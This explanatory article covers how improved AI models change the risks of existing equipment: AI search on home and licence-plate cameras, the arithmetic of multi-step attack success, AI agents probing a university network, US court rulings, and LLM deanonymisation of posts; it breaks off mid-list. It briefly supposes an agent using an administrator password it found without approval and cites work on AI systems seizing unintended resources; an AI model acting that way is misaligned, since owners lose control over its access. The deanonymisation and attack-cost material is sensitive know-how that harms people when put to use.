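# Existing infrastructure and the risks created by better AI models

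## How a better model changes the risk of equipment already in place

Cameras, databases, company accounts and industrial controllers often stay in service for many years. The people who approved them made assumptions about what users, intruders and software could do with them. AI models improve much faster than owners replace these systems, so a new model can make those assumptions wrong even when the systems themselves haven't changed.

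For years, a doorbell camera that a family installed in 2019 sent short alerts such as "motion detected" or "package detected", and anyone who wanted to know more had to scroll through the clips. On 1 October 2025 Google (2025) launched an upgrade of its home products to Gemini, its family of AI models, and promised it for every speaker, smart display, camera and doorbell it had made in the previous decade. According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, the owner can now get an alert that a delivery driver is placing a package on the porch and walking away. The owner can also type "What time did the kids get home?" to get the clips that answer the question, and can tell the model in the same app to lock the front door.

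After the upgrade, an ex-partner or a burglar who has the password to a home camera can ask when the children get home, instead of having to watch the footage to find out. The camera's lens, microphone and position are unchanged, and the same people know the password. Not all owners got the upgrade at once, because it began as an early access programme that they had to sign up for, and video search needs a subscription.

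### Infrastructure, affordances, permissions and assumptions

Infrastructure here means the sensors, data stores, interfaces, accounts and machines that a model can read from or act through, but not the model itself. It includes the doorbell, the stored clips, the household's Google account and the electronic lock.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, distinguish affordances from permissions, which people often lump together as "access". An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that an AI system has in a given setting, such as an internet connection or a payment account. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance, and in practice is usually a software-enforced rule on what an account may read, change or send. Their example is a social media site. A system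 may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish. It may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, in which case it can't publish until somebody supplies the connection.

Stix and colleagues use "capability" for what a system can do under ideal conditions. They point out that how close it comes to this in practice depends partly on its affordances, meaning what its surroundings offer. For example, a model that can write persuasive letters cannot send them without a mail account.

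Most of the trouble depends on the last term, the capability assumption, which is what the people who approved an installation assumed its users, attackers or software could not do. For the doorbell, the assumption might be that nobody will watch hundreds of hours of porch footage to learn a family's habits. No setting in the app records this assumption. The account's permission is something like "may view history", and it stays the same after the upgrade, although viewing history used to mean scrolling through footage and now means asking questions about it. Permissions limit what an account can reach, but they rarely limit how much a user can get out of it in a given time.

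Stix and colleagues list mistakes of this sort among the ways people could bring about a dangerous situation themselves. People might grant access "based on incorrect assumptions about the AI system". The doorbell case is slightly different and easier to miss, because the assumption was correct when somebody made it.

### What "overhang" means

An installation like this has a capability overhang, which is existing potential that goes unused until one missing part arrives. Here the potential lies in the camera, the clips and the link to the lock, and the missing part is a better model. Other writers use the same term, or a similar one, for quite different kinds of unused potential.

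The oldest term is "hardware overhang", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* when discussing how fast AI might advance after reaching human level. It refers to unused computing power. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Once one such system works, there could soon be many more. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first systems stay costly and rare.

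In March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used "overhang" in a different sense, to mean undiscovered capabilities in a model. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a blog, Clark wrote that OpenAI's new model GPT-4 had a capability overhang because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. He wrote that people would find out over the following years, and that until then nobody would know the full range of misuses either.

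OpenAI now uses "capability overhang" to mean a gap in adoption. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the distance between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, used the phrase differently, for the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. To the analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, such talk looks like a way for OpenAI to avoid admitting that it lacks a clear fit between its product and its market.

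The adoption sense of "overhang" is the most likely to cause confusion, because it makes the overhang sound like waste. OpenAI's remedy is wider access and more thorough use. But when the owner of an old database connects a capable model to it, that connection can both make fuller use of the model and turn a dormant risk into an active one.

Stix and colleagues describe a related idea, a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system already has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of human control, and only a catalyst is missing. The catalyst they have in mind is a malfunction, which includes the system's goals departing from what people intended. They are concerned with very large harms, up to human extinction. An infrastructure overhang can involve only the equipment on one porch, and the missing element is the AI's ability.

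### How the model reaches the equipment

A better model can reach old infrastructure in three ways. In an operator upgrade, the owner adds a better model or replaces the old one, as when a household accepts Gemini for its 2019 doorbell. In outside use, someone other than the owner uses a better model on the equipment, as when an intruder attacks a university's ageing servers with a newly released model. In an unsanctioned agent action, an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) uses access it was given in a way that nobody asked for or approved. For example, an agent told to repair a failing program might find an administrator's password in a shared folder and log in with it.

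These routes leave the owner with very different amounts of control. An operator upgrade has a date and somebody who agreed to it, though the decision may be the supplier's more than the customer's, and it can reach a very large number of devices. Stuff reported that Amazon told reporters in January 2026 that 97% of the devices it had ever shipped could run its upgraded assistant, Alexa+. About 600 million Alexa devices are in circulation. The new assistant can also do things the old one could not; GeekWire mentions booking tickets and making reservations. A speaker bought for playing music and setting timers can therefore become a way to spend money.

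An intruder can use a stronger model to attack a university's servers without the owner signing or installing anything, and the owner may never learn that the model exists. If the intruder rents the model from a company, the company can refuse the request or close the account. No company can do this if the intruder runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall those files.

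An unsanctioned agent action falls in between. The owner approved the agent and granted its permissions, but expected it to use them in a certain way. A weak agent that never looks in the shared folder, or cannot work out what the password opens, makes a careless permission look safe. Stix and colleagues describe a future system exploiting weaknesses to gain resources that people did not intend it to have, and they also cover owners who grant too much. They leave the details of misuse outside their scope, so their framework is least useful for outside use, where the person in charge of the model is not trying to be careful.

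### Why small gains can produce a jump

Models usually improve by degrees, and it would be natural to expect the risk to grow by degrees too. For long tasks it often doesn't. Suppose that a task has 32 steps, that a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself 32 times, or *p*³². (Thirty-two is also the number of steps in a simulated company network on which testers have measured successive models.)

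With *p* at 0.90, the model finishes the task about 3% of the time. At 0.98 it finishes about 52% of the time, and at 0.99 about 72%. In tests of single steps, the improvement from 90% to 98% looks modest, but it makes the model about fifteen times as likely to finish the whole task.

Small improvements at each step compound over a long task. If a task takes 32 steps, multiplying the chance of success at each step by 1.01 multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.01³², or about 1.37. A model with a 0.90 chance of success at each step has even odds of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 0.98 that length rises to 34 steps, and at 0.99 to 69. If an installation takes 32 steps to misuse, the weakest of these models would almost always fail, while the middle one would succeed slightly more than half the time. The installation's owner could watch the weakest model fail repeatedly and reasonably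 conclude that the installation was secure.

Real tasks differ from these assumptions in some important ways. Few tasks end at the first mistake, because a program that enters a wrong command can usually enter another. But failures can also attract attention. A bank locks an account after a few wrong passwords, and a network administrator may notice strange requests. The table shows the results for the same 32 steps under three sets of rules.

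| Chance of success per try | One try per step | One free retry per step | Unlimited tries, but half of all failures raise an alarm that ends the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 72% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 92% | 44% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 99% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 72% | over 99% | 85% |

Allowing the weakest model one retry without penalty at each step raises its chance of success per step from 0.90 to 0.99. So an installation that lets a user fail unnoticed and try again was already exposed to the older model, and the better one adds less risk than the single-try figures suggest. The risk increases most at installations where a mistake has serious consequences for the user. Whether an installation limits attempts and has alarms that somebody answers determines which column applies.

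Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 0.99 chance of completing each of 31 steps but only a 0.05 chance at the remaining one, perhaps because that step needs an unusual piece of engineering knowledge. It finishes all 32 about 4% of the time, almost the same as the model with a 0.90 chance at every step, but improvement would affect the two quite differently. Making the easy steps perfect raises the first model's total only to 5%, while raising its chance at the hard step to 0.90 brings the total to about 66%. Anyone who knows only that a model fails 96% of the time cannot tell which of the two kinds it is, and so cannot tell how close the next model is to succeeding.

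The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. A model that misreads the layout of a network at step 3 will probably go wrong at steps 4 and 5 for the same reason, and one that reads it correctly will find the later steps easier. When successes and failures cluster like this, the chance of finishing is usually higher than the product of the chances for each step, and the curve is less steep. The calculation shows how a jump can happen, but it is not a forecast for any particular building or network.

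### When a task becomes cheap

A better model can also raise risk without making anything newly possible, because many harmful tasks were always within human ability but took too long to be worthwhile. A patient person could always search a home camera's history by watching the footage. Kattukaran (2024), in *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini*, wrote that searching it with questions in plain language "simply wasn't possible before", which may be true of software. At eight times normal speed, a week of continuous footage takes 21 hours to watch, and hardly anyone would do that to find out whether the dog went near the cookies. A jealous partner might do it for one camera, but nobody would do it for a thousand unless each camera took almost no time or money to search.

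An experiment in computer security gives some idea of how far the cost of finding weaknesses has fallen. Clark's *Import AI 438* describes how researchers with Stanford, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI compared ten human security professionals, six existing AI agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS runs frontier models, the most capable of the day, through a supervising program and many sub-agents. Each participant received an account with a student's permissions. Together the participants found 49 distinct, confirmed weaknesses, and each found between 3 and 13. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

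People had found weaknesses in such networks for decades, so the AI models added no new kind of danger here, but they did lower the price of the work. Their hourly rate was about a third of a professional's. That is not a drastic reduction, and it is an imperfect measure because it doesn't account for how many hours each weakness took to find. But many copies of the software can run at once, while a professional has a limited number of hours to sell.

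Clark also argues from the experiment that ARTEMIS did much better than the existing agents because of the software around the models, so today's models are stronger than they appear. Clark calls this a "cyber capability overhang", in roughly the 2023 sense. The danger to the network's owner can therefore grow between model releases.

Reliability also affects the cost of each success. In the example of 32 steps with one try each, a model with a 0.90 chance of success per step needs about 29 attempts on average to complete the whole sequence once, and a model with a 0.98 chance needs about two. The better model could therefore cost ten times as much per attempt and still be cheaper per success. It would also leave far fewer failed attempts for somebody to notice.

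### Practical obscurity

Courts faced the problem of easy searching long before language models existed, as in the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet" of a man named Charles Medico. A rap sheet is the bureau's summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison, and the FBI kept them on more than 24 million people. Much of their content was already public, in the sense that anyone could in principle find the original court records.

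The government's lawyers argued that there was a privacy interest in keeping the "practical obscurity" of the sheets, and the Court adopted the phrase, which describes records protected only by the effort of finding them. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens contrasted what a person might find after "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations" with a computerised summary in one place. He wrote that a compilation can affect privacy more than all its separate pieces of information combined. The Court held that the FBI could withhold private citizens' sheets from third parties without weighing each request. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the rule too broad, and gave the example of a congressional candidate recently convicted of tax fraud.

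The opinion is useful here because it states an assumption about what people can do, and equipment owners seldom write such assumptions down. Paper records in scattered courthouses were safe to leave open because no ordinary person could gather them all. In 1989 it took federal money to prepare and index the summaries. A model that reads documents and matches names weakens that assumption, and its user needs no new permission because the records were already open.

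AI did not cause all of the change; an ordinary search index was enough to erode the ruling. In a 2011 commentary carried by the First Amendment Coalition, the journalist Josh Gerstein argued that a national online database of federal court records had already eroded it.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled again on stored records, this time the location histories that Google had collected from hundreds of millions of phone users. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to find out which phones were nearby. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the majority held that police carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment when they demand such data, even for a couple of hours of one person's movements. The decision restrains the police, but not a company or a thief that already holds a similar file.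 Google had meanwhile stopped keeping location histories on its servers and left them on users' devices, so a similar warrant addressed to Google would now produce nothing. The change also means that Google no longer has a central store of these histories for a better model to analyze.

### When a better model lowers the risk

A better model can also make existing equipment safer, because the same arithmetic applies to the owner's legitimate tasks. Over 32 steps, a model with a 0.90 chance of success per step makes about three mistakes on average if it continues after each one, while a model with a 0.99 chance makes about one mistake in every three runs. Replacing the weaker model therefore reduces risk where the main hazard is a blunder, such as deleting the wrong file or leaving a door unlocked. Google's camera upgrade has a small benefit of this kind, since a household has less reason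 to ignore alerts if the camera can distinguish a delivery from a passing shadow.

A better model may also refuse to do harm. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, or what it tends to do in ordinary use. A developer can improve both at once. In the university experiment, the unmodified versions of two existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, while ARTEMIS, which is also built on frontier models, went ahead with it.

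How much a model's refusals protect the equipment's owner depends on who chooses the model. A household that accepts an upgrade gets whatever caution the supplier trained into the new model, and an employer can pick an agent with a good record of staying within its instructions. If a model refuses an intruder's request, the intruder can try another model or use the same one inside different software.

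## Licence-plate and doorbell cameras that gained AI search

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. Most of its customers are police departments. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) counted more than 120,000 of these readers across the United States by August 2026. In 2025 Flock added AI search to the network, so police could look for a car by describing it in ordinary words. Amazon's Ring made a similar change to its home cameras that year. In both cases, the towns and households had agreed to narrower uses when they installed the cameras.

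### From plate numbers to descriptions

Plate readers have existed for more than two decades (Hart and Chen, *Eyes on the Road*, 2026). Flock's cameras photograph each vehicle, and the system stores the plate, the vehicle's characteristics, the place and the time (Stateline, *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*, 2026). An officer who enters a plate number gets a list of the times and places cameras recorded that car. Many departments share their records, so the list can cover several states.

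Police could do limited searches without a plate number well before 2025. After a series of robberies around Cleveland, Ohio, officers knew the make, model and colour of the robber's car from surveillance footage, but not its plate. They ran those details through two automated licence plate reader (ALPR) systems, Flock and its rival ELSAG, and found that cameras had recorded Lawrence Sturdivant's car near the robberies. Crocker (2026) describes the case in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*. A grand jury charged Sturdivant in October 2022, almost three years before Flock launched its main AI product.

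Such searches depend on categories the maker chose beforehand, such as colour or body type. Flock's FreeForm tool instead accepts a description in the user's own words. In an overview of Flock's expansion, the ACLU policy analyst Jay Stanley quotes the company's own example, a "landscaping trailer with a ladder". In August 2025 the company announced Flock Intelligence, which takes questions in plain language and searches records and images together. It finds a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025).

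Flock was also moving from still photographs to video. According to Stanley, the company announced that police could request live feeds from its plate readers, or 15-second clips of passing cars. A clip can show passengers and people on the pavement as well as the car. Stanley assumes police will be able to search for these people too, by their clothes, tattoos or beards, though Flock's published example concerns only a vehicle.

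### How a description finds a photograph

Software can make pictures searchable by description in two common ways, and either would produce the kind of search that Flock advertises. One converts pictures and words into lists of numbers that a computer can compare:

1. A developer trains a model on many millions of captioned pictures. The model learns to turn a picture into a list of numbers, perhaps 512 of them, and to turn a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts the model until a picture and its own caption produce similar lists, while a picture and somebody else's caption produce different ones.
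2. The camera company runs each stored photograph through the model once and saves the resulting list beside the time and place.
3. An officer types a description, and the model turns it into a list in the same way.
4. The software scores each photograph by how closely its list points in the same direction as the description's. For two lists *a* and *b*, the usual score is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common.
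5. The software discards photographs from the wrong dates or places and shows the officer the highest scores.

The other way is to have a model write a description of each picture and then search the text. Stanley compares this to having a police officer on every block who writes detailed notes about everyone who passes, down to the words on a T-shirt.

With either method, nobody has to decide in advance that ladders matter. The company can also process photographs that its cameras took before the model existed, if it still has them. Flock's cameras take billions of photographs a month, but storage is hardly an obstacle. At two bytes per number, a list of 512 numbers takes about one kilobyte, so the lists for a billion photographs would take about one terabyte.

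A search by description is less certain than a search by plate. Ranking software returns the highest-scoring pictures, so unless somebody sets a minimum score, it will return some even if no vehicle matching the description ever passed. Rare errors also add up across a large archive. If a model wrongly accepts one photograph in 10,000 and an officer searches two million, the results will include about 200 photographs of the wrong vehicles and may not include the right one.

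### How much watching the software replaces

One thousand cameras filming all day produce 24,000 hours of video, which would take 3,000 eight-hour shifts to watch. At $30 an hour, the wages would be $720,000 for each day of footage. No police department would pay that to look for a trailer, so the cost of watching protected anyone the police had no particular reason to look for.

Plate readers create less work than continuous video because they record only when something passes. The table assumes that each of the 1,000 cameras records 2,000 vehicles a day.

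| What the 1,000 cameras save in a day | Hours to look through it | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| One 15-second clip per vehicle | 8,333 | 1,042 |
| One photograph per vehicle, at two seconds each | 1,111 | 139 |

An officer can look through three dozen photographs from an AI search in a little over a minute. AI search saves less time in an ordinary investigation, though. If detectives know that a robbery took place at a certain corner around noon, they may need one hour of video from each of ten cameras, and they can watch all ten hours themselves. AI search makes the greatest difference when police don't know a time or place to start from, and these open-ended searches also include the most people who have nothing to do with a crime.

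The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model, which used to be a serious barrier. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told GeekWire in 2025 that AI advances had made the company's new dog-finding feature possible, and that Ring could not have built it at a reasonable cost even two years earlier.

### Ring's search for lost dogs

When someone reports a lost dog in Ring's app, a feature called Search Party uses AI to look for the dog in saved footage from nearby outdoor cameras that have the feature enabled. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets a notification and decides whether to share the clip. The search ends after a few hours unless someone renews it. Ring turned Search Party on by default in eligible cameras, so households that did not want to take part had to find the setting and turn it off.

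In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party that showed cameras activating across a neighbourhood to find a dog. Many viewers concluded that the cameras could find people in the same way. In the following week nearly half of social media conversations about Ring were negative and 14% were positive, according to the analytics company PeakMetrics, cited in Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash*. Some customers posted about destroying their cameras.

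Within days, Ring and Flock cancelled a partnership announced in 2025 that would have let Ring owners share footage through Flock when police asked for it. Ring said the work would take much more time and money than it had expected. Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a bad idea* (2026) notes that the announcement did not mention the advertisement. The link never went live, and both companies said they had not exchanged any customer's video. Search Party had no connection with Flock either, although angry members of the public conflated the two.

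Ring replied to its critics that Search Party "doesn't process human biometrics or track people" and that it looks only for dogs. Ring also keeps Search Party footage out of Community Requests, its service for police appeals to camera owners. This is a good answer to the charge that Search Party was already searching for people, but Ring can change the software on cameras it has already sold. Its Familiar Faces feature already recognises people a camera's owner has registered. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argued that Ring could one day combine face recognition with neighbourhood search. Ring has not announced any plan to do so.

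Siminoff told GeekWire that Ring does not balance privacy against benefits, because "you give 100% control to your customers". Camera owners do have a good deal of control over Search Party, including the final decision about each clip, but people walking past the house have none and usually won't know whether the feature is on.

### Which harms needed the better model

In May 2025, police in Texas searched 83,000 plate readers across the country for a woman who they said had self-administered an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) recounts the episode, drawing on reporting by the news site 404 Media. Sheriff Adam King of Johnson County told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death, and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital. Critics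 saw a state pursuing a woman across its borders. In either account, the police knew whom they wanted, and a plate number is enough for such a search. The search could cover the country because thousands of agencies shared their records, and it took place three months before Flock Intelligence launched.

Officers who tracked people they knew did not need AI search either, because they probably knew the person's car already and could type in the plate. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better ...* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* found nearly 50 police officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using Flock for unauthorised purposes. Many had looked for current or former partners, or for relatives. A narrower count in April 2026, on the Institute for Justice's *License Plate Readers* page, found at least 18 reported cases of police using plate readers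 to stalk romantic interests.

Local officers also ran searches for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Stanley describes nationwide search logs in which officers gave immigration work as their purpose. Flock says that ICE has no direct access to its system, but a local officer with an account can search the shared data on the agency's behalf.

In other cases the information was wrong. Police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint in August 2026 after a Flock alert linked her car to a homicide. Milwaukee police later said that an employee had failed to remove an old alert. Better image recognition could not have prevented that mistake, though it might prevent some of the misreadings that have led to other stops. Flock told Stateline that people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts. That figure leaves out unreported errors, and a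 stop like Newell's may not count as a Flock error because the camera read the plate correctly.

None of these cases depended on searching by description, which is evidence against blaming the new models for the harms documented so far. Plate numbers, shared databases and weak supervision were enough. But a plate search only finds where a known car went, while a description search finds cars that share a characteristic. An officer could search for vehicles with a certain political sticker, for example, without having anyone in mind. Flock also sells software that looks for suspicious patterns in the movements of all the vehicles in its database, without an officer having to describe anything.

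Misuse of this kind may also be harder to notice. If an officer looks up one woman's plate every night, the log shows the repeated searches, whereas a search for a blue hatchback with a roof box looks like ordinary police work. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence against misuse than it would be for plate searches, especially as the tools date only from 2025.

### The case for the cameras

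Police credit plate readers with finding missing people and tracking suspects in violent crimes. They used Flock in the search for the gunman in the December 2025 shooting at Brown University. Ring says a customer's video identified a new key witness, who helped police find the suspect's vehicle. Officers also used Flock to track and arrest a former policeman who, authorities said, had threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. That success is less clear, because a grand jury declined to bring charges. Amazon says Search Party has reunited more than one lost dog a day with its family.

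Studies are better evidence than individual successes, because companies and police departments choose which successes to publicise, and a single success can't show whether officers would have solved the case without the cameras. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, acknowledges that defenders of plate readers can point to research suggesting that they reduce car theft. Such a result would support plate reading, in which software compares each passing car with a list of stolen ones, but it would not show that searching by description adds any benefit.

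The Cleveland robberies are a better argument for description search, because the police had no plate and the car's appearance led them to a suspect. Witnesses who cannot remember a plate number often remember a dented door or a ladder on the roof. A tool that can search for such details could help in many of these cases, and a town that refuses it will probably leave some crimes unsolved. Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank in Washington, told Rankin and Lauer that a community has legitimate interests both in how police use information and in how well they prevent crime.

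### Retention limits and Flock's other changes

A retention limit requires the owner of a camera system to delete records after a set time. On 13 August 2026, after months of criticism, Flock cut its recommended limit from 30 days to seven. If cameras record at a steady rate, this reduces the number of records on file by about 77%. The ACLU recommends 48 hours, which would reduce the number by about 93% compared with 30 days.

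The shorter retention period should have little effect on police searches, since Flock said that roughly 90% of them already happen within a week of the data's collection. The other 10% may be disproportionately important, because long investigations look furthest back. For these investigations, Flock offers Evidence Mode, which preserves data that an officer has tied to a case number.

Deletion, unlike other safeguards, works however good the next model is. A rule about permitted searches has to anticipate what people will be able to search for, but no model can search a deleted photograph. A deletion rule also has to cover everything derived from the photograph. If a company deletes pictures after a week but keeps the descriptions or lists of numbers that its software made from them, much of the information survives. The data also has to be actually erased. In February 2026 the director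 of the FBI said that agents had recovered footage from the Nest doorbell of Nancy Guthrie, a missing woman, although people would have expected that footage to be gone.

A seven-day limit would not have prevented the worst abuses. Police looking for the woman in Texas wanted her latest location, and a stalker would want the same. An officer can also search every week and save the results. The limit mainly protects people against someone reconstructing their past movements, and only where local police adopt it. Stateline reports that existing customers can keep their current retention periods, and every community can still choose a period longer than seven days.

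Flock's other changes concern who may search and why:

- Officers must enter a case code for each search by the end of 2026. They can override this in an emergency, but the system flags the search for review.
- A city can choose which offences outside agencies may investigate with its cameras. It could allow searches for stolen cars, for example, and block those for immigration enforcement.
- Every police customer must use an audit tool that looks for abnormal searches. The system locks out a user whom it flags until the department has reviewed the activity.

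The ACLU doubts that officers will give honest reasons. Flock introduced a filter in June 2025 to block forbidden purposes, but officers found they could get past it by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe". The company then replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons. A case code is somewhat harder to invent if somebody checks it against the department's files, but an officer can still attach a real code to an unrelated search.

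In the week of Flock's announcement, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired four officers and two civilian employees over misuse that the audit tool had helped uncover. The ACLU objects that nobody outside Flock has evaluated the tool. Arrests and dismissals show how many people it caught, but nobody knows how many misused the system, so it could be catching 95% of them or 5%.

The ACLU called the shorter retention period a possible step in the right direction but had a reservation about Evidence Mode. The mode does little harm if it saves only the records that matter to a case, but if it saves every record a search returns, frequent searches could preserve large parts of the database indefinitely.

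EFF's *Too Little Too Late Flock Admits Their Technology Needs Reforms* (2026) calls the retention change the most consequential of Flock's reforms but argues that police should need a judge's warrant to search old plate records. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has accepted only that police should need an active case number. EFF points out that nothing stops Flock from reversing the reforms if police departments begin to leave for a less strict competitor.

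So far the visible pressure on Flock has come from opponents of its cameras. Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers. In early December 2026, DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a bulletin from a campaign against the cameras, linked to news reports that Flock was cutting 28% of its staff and that Columbus, Ohio, would let its contract expire. This pressure may keep Flock cautious for a while, but a city that leaves Flock can buy readers from another company, whose rules may be looser.

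### What US courts have held

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. If looking up where a car has been counts as a search under the amendment, police will usually need a warrant. Most courts have held that it doesn't, reasoning that anyone on the street can see a car and its plate. They rely on *United States v. Knotts*, in which the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper because drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. The justices left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance might call for a different rule.

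Two later Supreme Court decisions support the opposite view. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained a man's past locations from his mobile phone company. In June 2026 it reached a similar conclusion about Google's location histories. Lower courts disagree about whether plate records are comparable. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* stresses that the phone company's records in *Carpenter* contained about 101 locations a day for 127 days. Plate readers usually capture far fewer locations.

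In January 2026 a federal court in Virginia ruled for the city of Norfolk in residents' lawsuit over its Flock cameras. The court reasoned that the cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, which argues for the residents on appeal.

The main ruling the other way came on 1 October 2026, in *United States v. Kyle*. A deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, had looked up a car because it had California plates. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma ...* (2026) recounts that the deputy entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as reasons without having seen a violation. The lookup returned a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill held that it was an unconstitutional search and excluded the evidence.

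MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, warn against reading too much into *Kyle*. Hill acknowledged that nearly every other court had decided the question differently, and that plate records are less precise than phone records. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day. Hill also found that the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop, so a higher court might be able to uphold the result without ruling on plate readers. Under Flock's new default of seven-day retention, the same search might have returned about a dozen sightings, which could make searches without a warrant easier to defend in court.

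The day after *Kyle*, a California judge dismissed a suit under the state constitution against San Jose's network of nearly 500 cameras. Nishar and Crocker (2026) of EFF, which helped to bring the case, write in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that they will appeal. Reason reports that challenges have almost always failed. This describes the rulings as a whole better than Tokson's view that recent federal and state decisions suggest the cameras are unconstitutional.

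The latest ruling, in late November 2026, also favoured the police. Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude plate records from the trial of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis found Hill's reasoning in *Kyle* unpersuasive. In his view, a plate reader gives a snapshot of a car at one moment on a public road. Hill had worried about where the technology was heading, and Lewis answered that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities".

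Courts generally decide cases on the facts before them, so a ruling in favour of a camera network approves it as it was when police used it. A city that wins in court and then adds video or a better search tool cannot be sure the ruling covers the new system, but it can install the upgrade without going back to the judge. A court will consider the new system only if someone brings another case, and people whose cars turn up in a search by description may never find out.

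Appeals over plate readers are pending in the federal appeals courts for the Fourth, Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits. The Sixth Circuit case is *United States v. Sturdivant*, in which police found Lawrence Sturdivant by searching for the make, model and colour of a car. Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question" before ruling for the police in June 2025. According to Crocker, the court reasoned that Sturdivant had no expectation of privacy in a plate number that anyone could see. The officers, however, began their search without that number and got it from the database.

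## Stored personal data that models can link to names

The owner of a camera network can delete its footage, but once a company has published or sold personal data, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. The data's safety then depends on what later readers can do with it. Companies usually remove names, addresses and account numbers before releasing such data. They assume nobody will take the trouble to work out whom the remaining records describe, but language models have made this much easier.

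### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006 Netflix announced a $1 million contest to predict how its customers would rate films and published about 100 million past ratings for contestants to use. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the data as a table with a row for each of nearly 500,000 subscribers and a column for each of 17,770 films. Netflix had replaced usernames with random numbers.

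Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, compared anonymized Netflix ratings with ratings posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database. If the same few obscure films got similar scores at about the same time in both places, the same person had probably rated them. The researchers found the Netflix records of known users this way, which revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

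Their method needed structured data. Both sites stored titles, scores and dates, which a program could compare directly. The program could not use a forum post about the drive from a hospital job to a daughter's school. A person could learn a good deal from that post, but it might take them hours to read one account's history and search for its author.

### Linking accounts from ordinary writing

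*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do that reading and searching. The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. They summarised what each user had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile.

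Describing such results takes two measures. Precision is the share of guesses that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly finds, here 226 out of 338, or 67%. An attacker can usually raise one by giving up some of the other. If the agent had answered only when it was most confident, it might have made 100 guesses and got 99 right, for a precision of 99% and a recall of 29%.

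The researchers also tried the agent on people who really were anonymous, using partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent attempted 33 of the interviews and named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. There is no answer key to check the names against, so that count is less certain than the others.

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues used a process with four stages:

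1. A model reads a person's posts and summarises the revealing details, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
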